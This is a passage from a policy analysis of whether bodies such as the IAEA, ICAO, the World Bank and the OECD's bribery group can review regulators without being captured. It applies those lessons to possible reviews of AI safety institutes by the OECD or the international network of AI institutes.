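The combined agencies scored about nine points below all the others taken together, and the gap barely changed when Carrigan allowed for agencies' budgets and political leanings, or compared agencies within the same department. Agencies that combined other kinds of work usually did no worse than the rest, so the difficulty seems to be specific to regulation. (The Cato Institute's *Structured to Fail*, a review of the book, reports that combined agencies score 32% lower than pure regulators. On the dissertation's figures, the pure regulators score 32% higher, which puts the combined agencies about 24% lower.)

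The scores have weaknesses. The budget office worked for President George W. Bush, and Carrigan found that it rated agencies with conservative leanings markedly higher, so he adjusted for politics. The data include only eleven pure regulators. They also compare different agencies at roughly the same time, so they can't show what would happen if an agency were split in two.

Carrigan's most surprising result is that the combined agencies did equally badly at both jobs. They averaged 49.0 on their regulatory programmes and 48.2 on the rest. If they had been sacrificing regulation to their other purpose, the regulatory figure should have been clearly lower. His later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), traces much of the trouble to agencies that have to support and restrain the same people at once. Their staff are less sure how their work relates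 to the agency's goals. The IAEA's position is similar, because it advises a government on building reactors and then organises a review of that government's regulator.

If Carrigan's finding carries over to reviewers, confusion is as much a concern as leniency. A confused reviewer might make adverse findings about 50% of the captured regulators in the invented example and 25% of the sound ones. A clean report would then leave a 22% chance of capture, and an adverse finding would raise the chance only to 46%. Confusion makes both verdicts less informative, while leniency mainly weakens the clean report. However, it is a big step to apply a finding about American agencies to an international secretariat whose reviewers come on loan from national regulators and do not have the second duty themselves.

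Carrigan does not conclude that governments should always separate conflicting duties. In his formal model in *Clarity or collaboration* (2017), one organisation can do better than two when the tasks behind the duties need close coordination. He also studied the Minerals Management Service, which regulated American offshore drilling while promoting development and collecting revenue. The government broke it up after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. According to the Cato Institute review, Carrigan thinks the agency's conflicting duties were not the only cause of the failure, and attributes much of it to political pressure for more oil and revenue. A separate safety agency could have come under the same pressure.

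### Aviation safety audits

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, is perhaps the best evidence that a promoter can be a demanding reviewer. ICAO lists the economic development of air transport among its strategic goals, alongside safe and secure flight. It also audits the government authorities that oversee aviation safety in its member states, though it doesn't audit airlines or airports directly. By January 2025 it had audited 187 of these authorities, which oversee 99% of international air traffic.

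ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, which covers 2022 to 2024, explains how the audits are scored. ICAO divides a country's oversight system into eight critical elements, from basic aviation law to the resolution of safety problems. During that period, auditors marked each applicable question from a standard list of 790 as satisfactory or not satisfactory. A country's score is the percentage of these marked satisfactory. The average across the 159 states audited under the current system rose from about 62% in 2014 to 69% in 2024.

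Several features make these audits harder to soften than an IRRS mission. ICAO plans each year's audits itself, using earlier results, air traffic volume and each country's progress. Members have resolved to accept the audits unless they have compelling reasons not to, although ten activities were postponed at states' request in three years. Governments must also answer ICAO's formal requests for information, and ICAO can issue a finding against one that doesn't answer properly or on time.

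The burden of proof matters even more. ICAO auditors issue a finding when they cannot obtain enough evidence that a country complies, so a lack of evidence counts against the government. The IRRS team in India in 2015 reasoned almost the other way on one point, when it accepted that the regulator was independent in practice partly because it had noticed no interference.

ICAO doesn't appear to flatter the countries it audits. When it compared successive audits of the same countries over ten years, scores rose in 50 cases, by about 21 points on average, and fell in 39, by about 15. Some of the falls may reflect changes in the questions or real deterioration, but a reviewer anxious to please its members would probably have avoided many of them.

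ICAO publishes audit results on its website but restricts access to the platform that holds the detailed findings. If auditors find that a government is letting an airline, for example, operate below the minimum standards, and that this creates an immediate risk, ICAO declares a "significant safety concern" and gives the technical details to all member states. Those states can then act to protect their own passengers, so the finding has practical consequences that a recommendation from an IRRS team does not, even if the public never reads the details.

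ICAO's audits are strict about the independence of some bodies and vague about that of others. ICAO reports that only 44% of states have independent authorities for investigating accidents, and warns that a lack of independence from the courts and the aviation regulator can undermine an investigation's objectivity. This is a plainly adverse finding about more than half of ICAO's own members, though the report does not name them. ICAO also observes that supervising air traffic controllers is harder where the regulator and the air traffic service provider are under the same management. More than 40% of states have no effective system for that supervision.

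ICAO's eight critical elements require proper authority, money and staff for a regulator, and guidance on avoiding conflicts of interest. None requires the regulator to be separate from a ministry that promotes aviation, though individual audit questions may go further. Requiring separation would be awkward for some members, because national regulators can also have two duties. Biber cites the American statute that directs the head of the Federal Aviation Administration to encourage both the development of civil aeronautics and the safety of air commerce.

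ICAO's approach is close to one remedy in Biber's article, which is to make the neglected goal measurable. But governments can learn to satisfy the measure. ICAO complains that countries often write inspector guidance that mirrors the audit questions without explaining what to check. Scores are also higher for having aviation laws (78%) than for carrying out surveillance (63%) or resolving safety problems (57%). A standard list of questions would reveal a regulator placed inside the wrong ministry, but would be less useful for detecting one whose officials are afraid to offend anyone.

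Aviation may also be an easy case for combining promotion and safety. Aircraft cross borders, so a weak regulator in one country endangers passengers from many others, and those passengers' governments have a selfish reason to want strict audits. A radioactive release can cross borders too, but reactors do not routinely enter other countries as aircraft do.

### The World Bank's Doing Business rankings

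The World Bank's Doing Business report, which ranked countries each year by how easy their regulations made it to run a business, is the best-documented case of an international organisation changing a verdict on its own members. The report did not review regulators, and the main pressure on it in 2017 came from the Bank's need for money and support, not from a duty to promote an industry.

The Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate after its own reviews found irregularities in two editions of *Doing Business*. For *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021) collected about five million documents, reviewed 80,000 of them and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees.

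In 2017 the Bank was negotiating with its members for more capital, and Chinese officials were complaining that their country's 78th place did not reflect its reforms. The draft for the 2018 edition put China at 85th. China had improved, but its neighbours in the ranking had improved more. On 16 October a leader of the Doing Business team approved the report for printing. The next day, aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked the team to calculate China's rank with Hong Kong's data added to China's, which would have raised it to 70th.

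According to Machen and colleagues, the Bank's chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, then took over. She ruled out using Hong Kong for political reasons and asked for a calculation based on whichever of Beijing and Shanghai scored better, but that would also have lifted other countries. A few team leaders then worked with Simeon Djankov, a founder of the report who was advising Georgieva, to find data points that were open to reasonable question and they could change with little effect on the rest. They changed three, on starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes, which raised China's score by nearly a point and returned the country to 78th place.

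One of the three changes gave China more credit for a law on which experts disagreed. Such a change is very hard for outsiders to detect, because the published figure alone would look like a defensible judgement. The word "effectively" in the IAEA's standard allows similar discretion in an IRRS report.

For the 2020 edition, the investigators found that staff altered data to move Saudi Arabia above Jordan to the top of the list of most improved countries. They thought the likely reason was a wish to reward Saudi Arabia. The country was paying the Bank for advice, some of it on matters that the rankings measured, and Djankov had predicted in a speech there that the advice would bring significant gains. This comes closer to the IAEA's situation, because an organisation that helps a country improve has an interest in reporting that it has improved. Most of the employees interviewed raised this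 conflict of interest.

Djankov also ordered the team not to count three reforms by Azerbaijan, although its own check had confirmed most of the country's data. Machen and colleagues report that several employees thought he had a personal animus against the country. If they were right, this was selective bias, which makes criticism unreliable too. The team could not cite a rule to stop him because the procedures were largely unwritten. Many employees also said they feared retaliation.

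The people accused gave different accounts:

- Kim said that his staff might have misread his wish to be kept informed about China's rank as an instruction to improve it, though he also thought it unlikely that they had acted on their own. The investigators found no proof that he directly ordered improper changes.
- Georgieva denied asking Djankov to get involved. In a statement to Devex, quoted in *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities*, she said she disagreed "fundamentally with the findings and interpretations" about her role. She was by then head of the International Monetary Fund, whose board reviewed the matter and kept her in the post.
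- Djankov denied any role in revising the 2018 edition, and said he did not remember an email in which he approved the changes. He defended his scepticism about Azerbaijan. He said that the push to change Saudi Arabia's data came from two senior officials for the region, who denied suggesting that Jordan should lose its place.

The investigators did not accuse Chinese officials of anything improper, and considered it normal for governments to take a keen interest in their rankings. Even without a threat from the country under review, a reviewer's own leaders can distort a verdict because they know which result its government wants.

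The Bank's later conduct was better. After someone reported the irregularities internally in June 2020, the World Bank paused the next edition and began its reviews. Its board released the investigators' report the day after they submitted it, according to the World Bank's *Statement on Release of Investigation into Data Irregularities in Doing Business* (2021), and the Bank stopped publishing the rankings. But Paul Romer, who had been responsible for the 2017 edition, the one before the changes to China's data, writes in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* that he had already expressed deep concern about how easily people could manipulate the rankings.

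### Five questions for a reviewer

These cases suggest five questions to ask about any international body that offers to judge a regulator's independence.

- Does promotion outrank safety in its mandate? On Biber's theory, staff who cannot fully meet two goals will neglect the one that is harder to measure and brings less reward. A mandate that also ranks it lower makes this more likely.
- Who sets the scope and chooses the team? ICAO decides which countries to audit and asks them all the same questions, so a government has little chance to steer auditors away from its weak points.
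- Can it publish against the host's wishes? ICAO can at least tell every other member about a serious danger.
- Has it a written standard of independence? At the World Bank, the lack of written rules let a manager change results and left staff with nothing to cite against him.
- Has it found against powerful members? The changes to China's data show why a record of criticising small countries would not be enough.

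The answers for the IAEA are mixed:

| Question | Answer for the IAEA |
|---|---|
| Does promotion outrank safety? | Yes. Promotion is an objective in the Statute, and safety is a power |
| Who sets scope and team? | The IAEA and the host agree the scope; the IAEA recruits the team in consultation with the host |
| Can it publish against the host's wishes? | No, although it issues its own press releases |
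| Has it a written standard? | Yes, but much depends on the word "effectively" |
| Has it found against powerful members? | Sometimes. It made a recommendation to India but only a suggestion to Japan in 2007 |

Governments' ability to withhold reports does less damage than it seems to, at least for people who know that a mission took place. Suppose that governments published every clean report and withheld every adverse one. With the neutral reviewer of the worked example, a missing report would then mean a 75% chance that the regulator was captured, and a published clean report would be as informative as before. In practice a government may withhold a good report out of habit or slowness, so a missing report is weaker evidence of capture than this, but it should still make people somewhat suspicious.

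Only one of the five questions is about promotion. Removing that duty from the IAEA's Statute would not change the hosts' influence over scope and publication. ICAO also has a duty to help its industry grow, yet it does better on both scope and publication because its members agreed to audits that they do not control. The IAEA's members could do the same without changing the Statute's objectives, but after Fukushima they turned down a much weaker commitment to host reviews.

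## The OECD as a possible reviewer of AI institutes

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, with a secretariat in Paris that compares their policies, writes standards and organises peer reviews. It does not review AI safety institutes for capture. If governments wanted such reviews, the OECD would be an obvious candidate to carry them out, because it adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI and has published some very critical reviews of its own members. It also has a duty to promote the use of AI.

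### The growth aim and the AI Recommendation

Article 1 of the OECD's founding Convention, which twenty governments signed in December 1960, commits the organisation to promoting policies designed to achieve "the highest sustainable economic growth and employment" (reprinted in English in the Dutch official gazette, Officiële Bekendmakingen, 1961). This aim is much more general than the IAEA's. It favours no particular industry, so on its own it isn't a promotional mandate. An OECD reviewer could even serve this aim by exposing an institute that had grown too close to one AI company, because protecting an incumbent from competition can hold back growth.

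The duty to promote AI comes from the OECD's later *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which ministers revised in 2024. It begins with five principles for everyone who develops or uses AI. One is that AI systems should be robust, secure and safe, and the 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. The Recommendation then makes five recommendations to governments. The first is to invest in AI research, and another is to promote a policy environment that helps AI systems move from research into use. The OECD's Digital Policy Committee must also provide a forum for discussion "to promote trust in and adoption of AI".

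That last instruction is a promotional mandate, and it still applied to the committee's work in 2025 and 2026. Much of that work is about the uptake of AI, including studies of how governments and small firms can use it. OECD Secretary-General Mathias Cormann described the principles in 2024 as promoting "innovation with humans at the centre". The OECD also studies the harm AI does and runs a public monitor of AI incidents, so it does more than advocate for AI.

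The IAEA's Statute formally ranks promotion above safety. The OECD's Recommendation instead treats its principles as complementary and says they should be considered as a whole. Its preamble, however, supports trustworthiness partly because it is "a key factor for the diffusion and adoption of AI", and expresses the hope that companies will compete on it. Fischer made much the same argument about nuclear power, and in the long run it may be right about AI too. In the short run, though, an institute may improve safety but slow adoption if it publishes a worrying test result the week before a popular product goes on sale.

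One passage in the Recommendation would be particularly awkward for a reviewer of AI institutes. It says governments should adapt their rules and "assessment mechanisms" for AI, where appropriate, to encourage innovation and competition in trustworthy AI. An AI institute is plausibly an assessment mechanism, so a review team that applied the passage literally would ask whether the institute's tests encouraged innovation, and a captured institute could easily pass. The Recommendation does not require people who test AI to be independent of the companies that make it or the ministries that want it to succeed.

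### What the OECD already examines in AI

The OECD reviews the AI policies of individual countries, and published reviews of Germany and Egypt in 2024. These reviews cover a country's whole effort, from research and computing power to skills and business use, and advise the government on how to get more out of AI. The independence of a testing body could easily be a minor item in a review this broad.

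The OECD also runs the reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process, which the G7 countries began in 2023 under Japan's presidency. The G7 agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and in February 2025 the OECD launched a common questionnaire on how developers follow it. Companies describe how they identify risks, test their models and protect them from theft. The OECD publishes their answers but does not audit them.

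A reviewer of institutes could make some use of these reports. If a company described thorough testing for biological risks, but the national institute had found the testing inadequate and not said so, the reviewer would have reason to ask why. But the framework also gives the OECD a reason to stay on good terms with developers, since they can stop taking part. AI institutes have a similar reason, because they rely on developers for access to models. If an OECD team criticised an institute for deferring to a company, other OECD staff might still need that company to submit its next report.

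### How the bribery group reviews its members

The best evidence that the OECD can be strict comes from its work on foreign bribery. The Anti-Bribery Convention of 1997 requires its parties to criminalize bribing foreign officials to win business. Governments are tempted to ignore bribes that bring in large export orders, so Article 5 prohibits investigators and prosecutors from being influenced by the national economic interest, relations with another state or the identity of the suspects. To check compliance, reviewers have to judge whether officials can do their work without yielding to the government's economic wishes. A review of an AI institute would have to make a similar judgment.

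The body that checks is the Working Group on Bribery, whose members represent the 46 parties to the Convention. The OECD's *Working Group on Bribery* describes a series of evaluations that every party goes through. In the British review of 2008, the steps were as follows:

- The government answered a long questionnaire.
- Examiners from two other countries, with OECD staff, visited for three days and met officials, companies, lawyers and civil society groups.
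- The government commented on a draft.
- The whole group adopted the report, and the OECD published it.

The group adopts such reports by "consensus minus one", so the country under review cannot veto the findings. If a government then does too little, the group can issue a public statement or send a high-level mission. A public dashboard shows which countries are under extra monitoring. An IRRS mission, by contrast, usually starts with an invitation from the host country, which can keep the report private.

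The OECD's foreign bribery group routinely makes adverse findings. National Law Review reports that two years after one evaluation, Italy had fully implemented 18 recommendations, partly implemented 7 and not implemented 23. *OECD group's foreign bribery reports on Latvia, Slovakia highlight work to do* (Boguslawski, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the group commended Latvia's progress but identified significant shortcomings in Slovakia. At a meeting in March 2025, the group rejected Poland's action plan as insufficient and agreed to send letters to the justice ministers of Norway and Spain, according to the OECD's *Public Summary Record* (2025). Members also discussed a mission to Peru that had raised concerns about the independence of prosecutors.

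These reviews do not guarantee that governments will act. The OECD's *5 key data insights on how the worlds largest economies are combatting* (2026) still found significant gaps in enforcement and uneven progress between countries. But this group is plainly willing to make unwelcome findings, which is what matters for a reviewer.

### Britain and the BAE inquiry

The hardest test came from Al Yamamah, a large arms deal in which BAE Systems supplied Saudi Arabia under a set of contracts. Britain's Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which investigates and prosecutes foreign bribery, opened an inquiry into the deal in July 2004. The OECD's *United Kingdom* (2008), the report of the group's special review, describes how pressure to stop the inquiry grew.

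In December 2005 the Attorney General's office asked ministers for their views on the public interest, quoted Article 5 in full and told them to take it into account. Ministers replied that the article might not apply to an "early view" of whether an investigation was viable. They then wrote at length about British exports and relations with Saudi Arabia. The Attorney General allowed the inquiry to continue in January 2006, and again in September. By then Saudi officials had allegedly threatened to end co-operation against terrorism, and the government did not deny this in court.

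On 8 December 2006 Prime Minister Tony Blair wrote to the Attorney General. He acknowledged that Article 5 ruled out economic considerations and based his case on national security, but he also mentioned the difficulty the inquiry posed for negotiations over the sale of Typhoon fighter aircraft. Six days later the SFO's director ended the inquiry. The following June, Blair said that continuing would have cost thousands of British jobs.

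The bribery group publicly expressed serious concern in January 2007. On the eve of the group's March meeting, the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International (2007) wrote to the OECD, arguing that the British government's national security reason itself violated Article 5. At the meeting, the group decided to examine Britain further (OECD, 2007).

The group sent Britain 125 questions. Two months later the government returned a memorandum that did not refer to them by number and left many unanswered, including some about BAE. The examiners got much of their evidence elsewhere. Campaigners had challenged the SFO's decision in court, and the case led the government to release internal letters and notes. In July 2008 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the director had acted lawfully and that Article 5 did not bind him in domestic law. Four of the judges doubted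 whether he could responsibly have decided otherwise.

The examiners, from Canada and France, criticised the handling of the case anyway. They pointed out that the court had considered only what a prosecutor could do, while their review also covered what ministers had done. The British government had argued that the views of people other than the decision-maker were outside the OECD's remit. If the examiners had accepted this, they could not have examined most of the pressure.

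Their main difficulty was that the government had cited both the economy, which Article 5 clearly forbids as a reason, and national security, which it might allow. They declined to settle whether national security was a valid exception, which was less than Transparency International wanted. They assumed for the sake of argument that it was, and asked whether prosecutors had subjected it to "strict scrutiny". They argued that the stronger the forbidden reasons for dropping a case, the more closely prosecutors should examine the permitted one, because it may be a cover for the others.

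By this test the process had been poor. The only person who had told the SFO directly about the security risk was the British ambassador to Saudi Arabia. According to BAE, he had also been involved in the negotiations over the Typhoons, so the examiners raised the possibility of unconscious bias. The SFO never consulted the security services itself. The examiners found very little evidence that anyone in government had looked for an alternative to ending the inquiry, such as protesting to the Saudi authorities after the threats or consulting allies. They noted the director's assurance that economic arguments had not tainted his decision, but strongly regretted the effect of those arguments on the whole process. They also noted that in February 2007, shortly after the director and the Attorney General had disagreed in public about the merits of the case, the director's appointment was renewed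 for only one year.

The bribery examiners looked into independence much more thoroughly than the IRRS team did in India in 2015, when it relied partly on the word of the regulator's superior. The examiners treated a similar assurance as one piece of evidence and compared it with the letters.

In October 2008 the group said it was "disappointed and seriously concerned" about British law, as OECD (2008) reported. It wanted a modern bribery law, an end to any power of the Attorney General to instruct the SFO in individual foreign bribery cases, and quarterly progress reports. Although the OECD has a duty to promote growth and Britain was one of its largest members, the group also warned that business partners and development banks might need to check British companies more carefully, which could have caused those companies to lose contracts.

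Parliament passed a new Bribery Act in 2010. The group deserves some of the credit, though Britain's Law Commission was already working on reform when the report came out. The SFO did not reopen the Saudi inquiry.

### The American pause of 2025

On 10 February 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA), the American law against bribing foreign officials. The order's title gave economic interests as a reason, whereas the British government had claimed that such interests did not decide the BAE case. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Restores American Competitiveness and Security in FCPA Enforcement* (2025) said that enforcement drained resources from American businesses, and listed an order on American leadership in AI among the president's other measures for competitiveness. A reviewer who criticised an American AI institute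 could therefore come into conflict with the same policy.

Just Security, a website on law and policy, reports that the Department of Justice dismissed nearly half of its pending FCPA investigations. In June 2025 the department issued new guidelines for bringing cases, which have four goals, including safeguarding the competitiveness of American business.

The bribery group met a month after the order. American officials gave an oral update, other countries expressed concern about the implications for the Convention, and the group invited the United States to report back in June. According to Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Summer Review 2025* (2025), a law firm's digest, the media reported that some of these concerns were about whether the order violated American obligations.

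This was a mild response. The public record attributes the concern about the United States to "other Parties", whereas the group itself expressed concern about Denmark, which had been late with its reports, and agreed to invite the Danish ambassador to the next meeting. In 2007 the group had publicly criticised Britain within about a month of the BAE decision. Some of the difference is reasonable, because the American order was new and temporary, and the letters to Norway and Spain came after those countries had failed to carry out earlier recommendations. The British review also took until October 2008 to produce findings, so one meeting is a poor measure of how the group will eventually judge the United States.

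Sharper criticism came from people who no longer worked for the OECD and could speak without waiting for 46 governments to agree on a text. The International Bar Association's *Trump’s ‘America First’ stamp on foreign bribery enforcement* reports that Nicola Bonucci, the organisation's former legal director, wrote to the US attorney general with two former chairs of the bribery group and others. They warned that weaker enforcement would probably expose American companies to more demands for bribes. Bonucci had been on the team that examined Britain in 2008.

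American enforcement did resume. Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Autumn Review 2025* (2025) describes the first new indictment in August, a conviction in September and a settlement in November under which the telecoms company Millicom agreed to pay a $60 million fine. In the September case, prosecutors told the court that the defendant, the head of an American uniform company, had competed with other American companies for the same contracts, and that the department had reviewed the case under the president's order and approved it. An examiner applying Article 5 as the 2008 team did would ask what happened to similar cases in which the only losers were foreign companies. The government could reply that prosecutors everywhere have limited resources and must set priorities, which is true, but Article 5 prohibits them from choosing cases according to whether the losers were American.

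In 2020, the group examined whether national political or economic interests had improperly affected American FCPA cases, in a review led by experts from Britain and Argentina. It concluded that they had not, and Global Anticorruption Blog's *The OECD Rightly Rejects Claims that U.S. FCPA Enforcement Is Improperly Politicized* (2020) agreed. The review is evidence that the group will examine its most powerful member for such influence, but not yet evidence that it will report findings that member does not want.

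### Reviews of economic regulators

The OECD also reviews economic regulators, which oversee prices, access and service in industries such as energy, telecoms and transport. Its staff and officials from other countries' regulators assess a regulator's duties, resources, decision-making and results. They have reviewed bodies in countries including Ireland, Mexico, Peru and Portugal. These reviews resemble IRRS missions more than bribery reviews, because the regulator normally asks for them.

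The OECD's written advice on independence is more detailed than the IAEA's standard. Its 2014 principles discourage governments from giving a regulator conflicting functions unless doing so has a clear public benefit and the risk can be managed. Its 2017 guidance on resisting undue influence covers clear roles, accountability, funding, the independence of leaders and the behaviour of staff, including moves between regulator and industry.

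Much of this advice would suit an AI institute. A reviewer could ask who appoints the director and for how long, whether the ministry could cut the budget after an unwelcome test, and where the staff go when they leave. But the OECD wrote the advice for regulators, which usually have a legal right to demand information from companies. It doesn't cover an institute that depends on a developer's goodwill for access to a model, and this dependence may be the most important way an AI company could influence its tester.

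These reviews are also weaker evidence of the OECD's ability to resist its own interests than the bribery reviews are. The OECD has no particular duty to promote power companies, and a regulator may welcome criticism of its ministry.

### The five questions

The five questions came from comparing the IAEA with reviewers in aviation and at the World Bank. Their answers for the bribery group are very different from their answers for a review of AI institutes under the OECD's present rules.

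| Question | Bribery reviews | Reviews of AI institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Does promotion outrank safety? | No. The Convention bars economic interest from decisions on cases | Not formally, but the OECD must promote adoption and values trust partly as a means to it |
| Who sets scope and team? | The group, which uses examiners from other countries | Probably the OECD and the host together |
| Can it publish against the host's wishes? | Yes | Only if governments agreed to this beforehand |
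| Has it a written standard? | Yes, Article 5 | No, though the guidance for economic regulators is a start |
| Has it found against powerful members? | Yes against Britain; its first response to the American pause was mild | It has no record |

The OECD has therefore shown that it can run a strict review, but it has not set one up for AI institutes. A review of an AI institute would not be equally strict just because the OECD published it.

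### The case for trusting it, and the limits of the bribery analogy

The usual worries about the OECD concern business influence, money and membership. The bribery group's record answers some of them.

Business regularly takes part in the OECD's work. Business at OECD, an official advisory body also known as BIAC, reports to the bribery group. Industry representatives sat with governments, trade unions, academics and others on the group of more than 50 experts that helped to prepare the AI principles, and the OECD's current network of AI experts also includes people from companies. This access did not prevent critical findings on bribery, where business has mixed interests because an honest exporter loses orders to a rival that pays bribes. Reviewing AI institutes could be more difficult, because a few developers hold much of the expertise and are also the companies whose influence a review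 would examine.

Some of the funding comes from voluntary contributions. In March 2025 France announced a contribution to the bribery group's programme, while Canada and Britain asked how the group would pay for its chair's travel. A new programme on AI institutes would probably need similar contributions, and the governments most likely to pay are the ones with institutes to review. But France, Canada and Britain also undergo bribery reviews, and there is no sign that a contribution has led to a gentler report for any of them.

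Membership is a harder problem to solve. China, India and Singapore all have bodies that work on AI safety, but none of the three countries belongs to the OECD. Some belong to the Network, the international group of AI institutes, and the OECD's AI work is open to non-members that adopt the Recommendation. Non-members can also join a particular review, as eight parties to the bribery Convention have done, including Brazil and South Africa. But neither China nor India is a party to that Convention. An OECD review would probably cover most Western institutes and miss China, which has the strongest AI industry outside the United States.

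Defenders of the OECD could fairly say that its duty to promote growth did not stop it from embarrassing Britain over a huge export contract. The BAE case does show that a promotional duty need not produce a lenient review. It is less reassuring about AI, because a strict finding on bribery did not clearly conflict with the OECD's aim of promoting growth. Bribery generally makes trade less efficient, and a bribe that helps one country's exporter does so at the expense of exporters elsewhere, so members have a selfish reason to be strict with each other. France, for example, supplied half the lead examiners and makes its own fighter aircraft.

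With AI, by contrast, the members' interests may favour lenient reviews. If most of them want rapid adoption, they may all prefer institutes that reassure the public, and one country's overly lenient institute need not harm the others. A country might still resent a neighbour whose lax institute attracted developers, or fear that a dangerous model approved abroad would be used at home. Those concerns could make reviewers stricter, as the fear of unsafe foreign aircraft does in aviation, but the bribery reviews don't show that they would.

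Reviewers would also find evidence harder to get. The BAE decision became public partly because the inquiry was already known and the company was publicly traded, and a court case then revealed the government's letters. An AI institute might drop a planned test after a call from a developer without anyone outside knowing. The 2008 examiners criticised Britain for having no general requirement to record the public interest reasons for ending an investigation. Checking for a similar requirement at an AI institute would be valuable, though a government could refuse to show foreign reviewers its records on grounds of commercial secrecy or national security.

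The largest difference is legal, because bribery reviews rest on a treaty in which every party has agreed to let the others monitor it. When the OECD suspended Russia from the bribery group in April 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, it still made an exception for monitoring under the Convention. The treaty has few means of forcing a government to comply and relies mainly on pressure from other members, but it commits each country in advance to being reviewed and doesn't let it block the report.

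The AI Recommendation is not legally binding. Governments that adopt it are expected to do their best to follow it, but it does not oblige them to open their institutes to foreign examiners. The OECD could begin with volunteers, as it does with economic regulators, but the institutes most in need of a review might not volunteer. Britain left many of the bribery group's 125 questions unanswered and still received a critical report, but it could have declined the review if no treaty had required it.

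## The international network of AI safety institutes as a possible reviewer

The AI institutes could also review one another. These government bodies, which test advanced AI, already compare their methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network, or NAAIMES). The Network has no review function. If its members agreed to check each other for capture, would outsiders have good reason to believe the results?

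### The Network's work since 2024

Nine countries and the European Commission launched the Network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the membership was the same in July 2026. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as the members then called it, planned work in four areas:

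- research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI;
- common practices for testing it;
- shared approaches to matters such as interpreting test results;
- involving countries at all levels of development.

The members qualified all four plans with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so none of them promised to share any particular result. The plan for testing allowed for joint exercises, which would come closest to a review. If two institutes test the same model and one reports a much lower score, that institute has to explain why. But an institute could do well in a joint exercise and still withhold an awkward result from its domestic testing.

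The members adopted the Network's present name after meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator. In February 2026 they published eight points of agreement, listed in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The points concern good scientific practice, such as deciding in advance what a test is for and reporting methods fully enough for others to repeat the work.

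The Network met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a machine learning conference. Industry leaders and civil society groups attended, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), and the Network completed its first detailed guide. That guide, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), is for third-party evaluators, who test models they did not build. It covers only automated tests, in which software, often another language model, marks the answers. It leaves out several harder kinds of work, including attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents, and studies of whether a model helps people do things they otherwise couldn't. The members plan to give particular attention to agents next.

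### Trust as a means to adoption

The 2024 mission statement described the institutes as technical organisations that "aim to advance AI safety". It presented innovation as something that cooperation on safety would help bring about.

Later texts put more weight on getting people to use AI. The UK government's announcement of the new name, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, described public trust as "vital to AI adoption", which it said would bring jobs and business opportunities. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said the Network's mission was to "make trust the foundation of progress". The February 2026 summary began with the need "to build trust and support confident adoption". In the Seoul guide, the Network called third-party evaluators "crucial to supporting trusted adoption of advanced AI". It also wrote that governments and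 businesses need good measurement to assess how best to adopt AI, though some of them might do better to assess whether to adopt it at all.

These sentences explain why testing is useful. They do not require anyone to increase the use of AI, so they are weaker than the IAEA's Statute, or even the OECD's instruction to its digital committee to promote adoption. They are partly true, because a hospital is more likely to buy a system that someone competent has tested.

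Adoption depends on how much people trust AI, whether or not the trust is deserved. An honest institute raises confidence in good models and lowers it in bad ones. If its government judges it by how widely people use AI, only the reassuring results will look like success. Adoption is also much easier to count than accidents that didn't happen, so Biber's theory of agencies with several goals suggests that the institute is likely to put adoption ahead of safety.

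Reviewing the institutes would add to this problem. A favorable report would reassure the public about an institute whose own tests are meant to reassure them about AI, just as an IAEA review can reassure the public about a nuclear regulator. An adverse finding would cast doubt on every test the institute had published, including those it had done well.

### What governments ask of their institutes

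The American institute has the clearest promotional mandate. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) names the centre as "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. Government" for testing and research on commercial AI. Lutnick said it would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" while keeping AI systems secure.

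The centre kept serious safety duties, including testing whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and looking for hidden backdoors in the AI systems of America's adversaries. But it must also represent American interests abroad, to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Its parent body, NIST, has similar aims. When NIST announced an AI agreement with the research organisation MITRE, its acting director said the goal was "to remove barriers to American AI innovation".

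The centre is in a similar position to the old Atomic Energy Commission, except that it has no power to license anything. It tests companies' products and is also supposed to help those companies succeed, a combination that Carrigan blamed for much of the poor performance of agencies with several purposes.

The other members' positions are less explicit. CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 brief from a European think tank, describes where several of them sat and what they did:

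| Body | Parent organisation | Main work | Early funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Testing models before and after release; safety research | £100 million |
| EU AI Office | European Commission's digital directorate | Enforcing the EU's AI law; codes of practice; testing for systemic risk | €46.5 million |
| Japanese institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Designing tests; research on standards | Unclear |
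| Singaporean centre | Infocomm Media Development Authority | Testing; safe design; labelling AI content | S$50 million |

Canada had budgeted 50 million Canadian dollars over five years for its institute. CFG singles out the EU AI Office and the Singaporean centre for their wider remit, which obliges them to balance safety against innovation and adoption. Because the AI Office can enforce the law, a developer that dislikes its tests can't simply stop cooperating.

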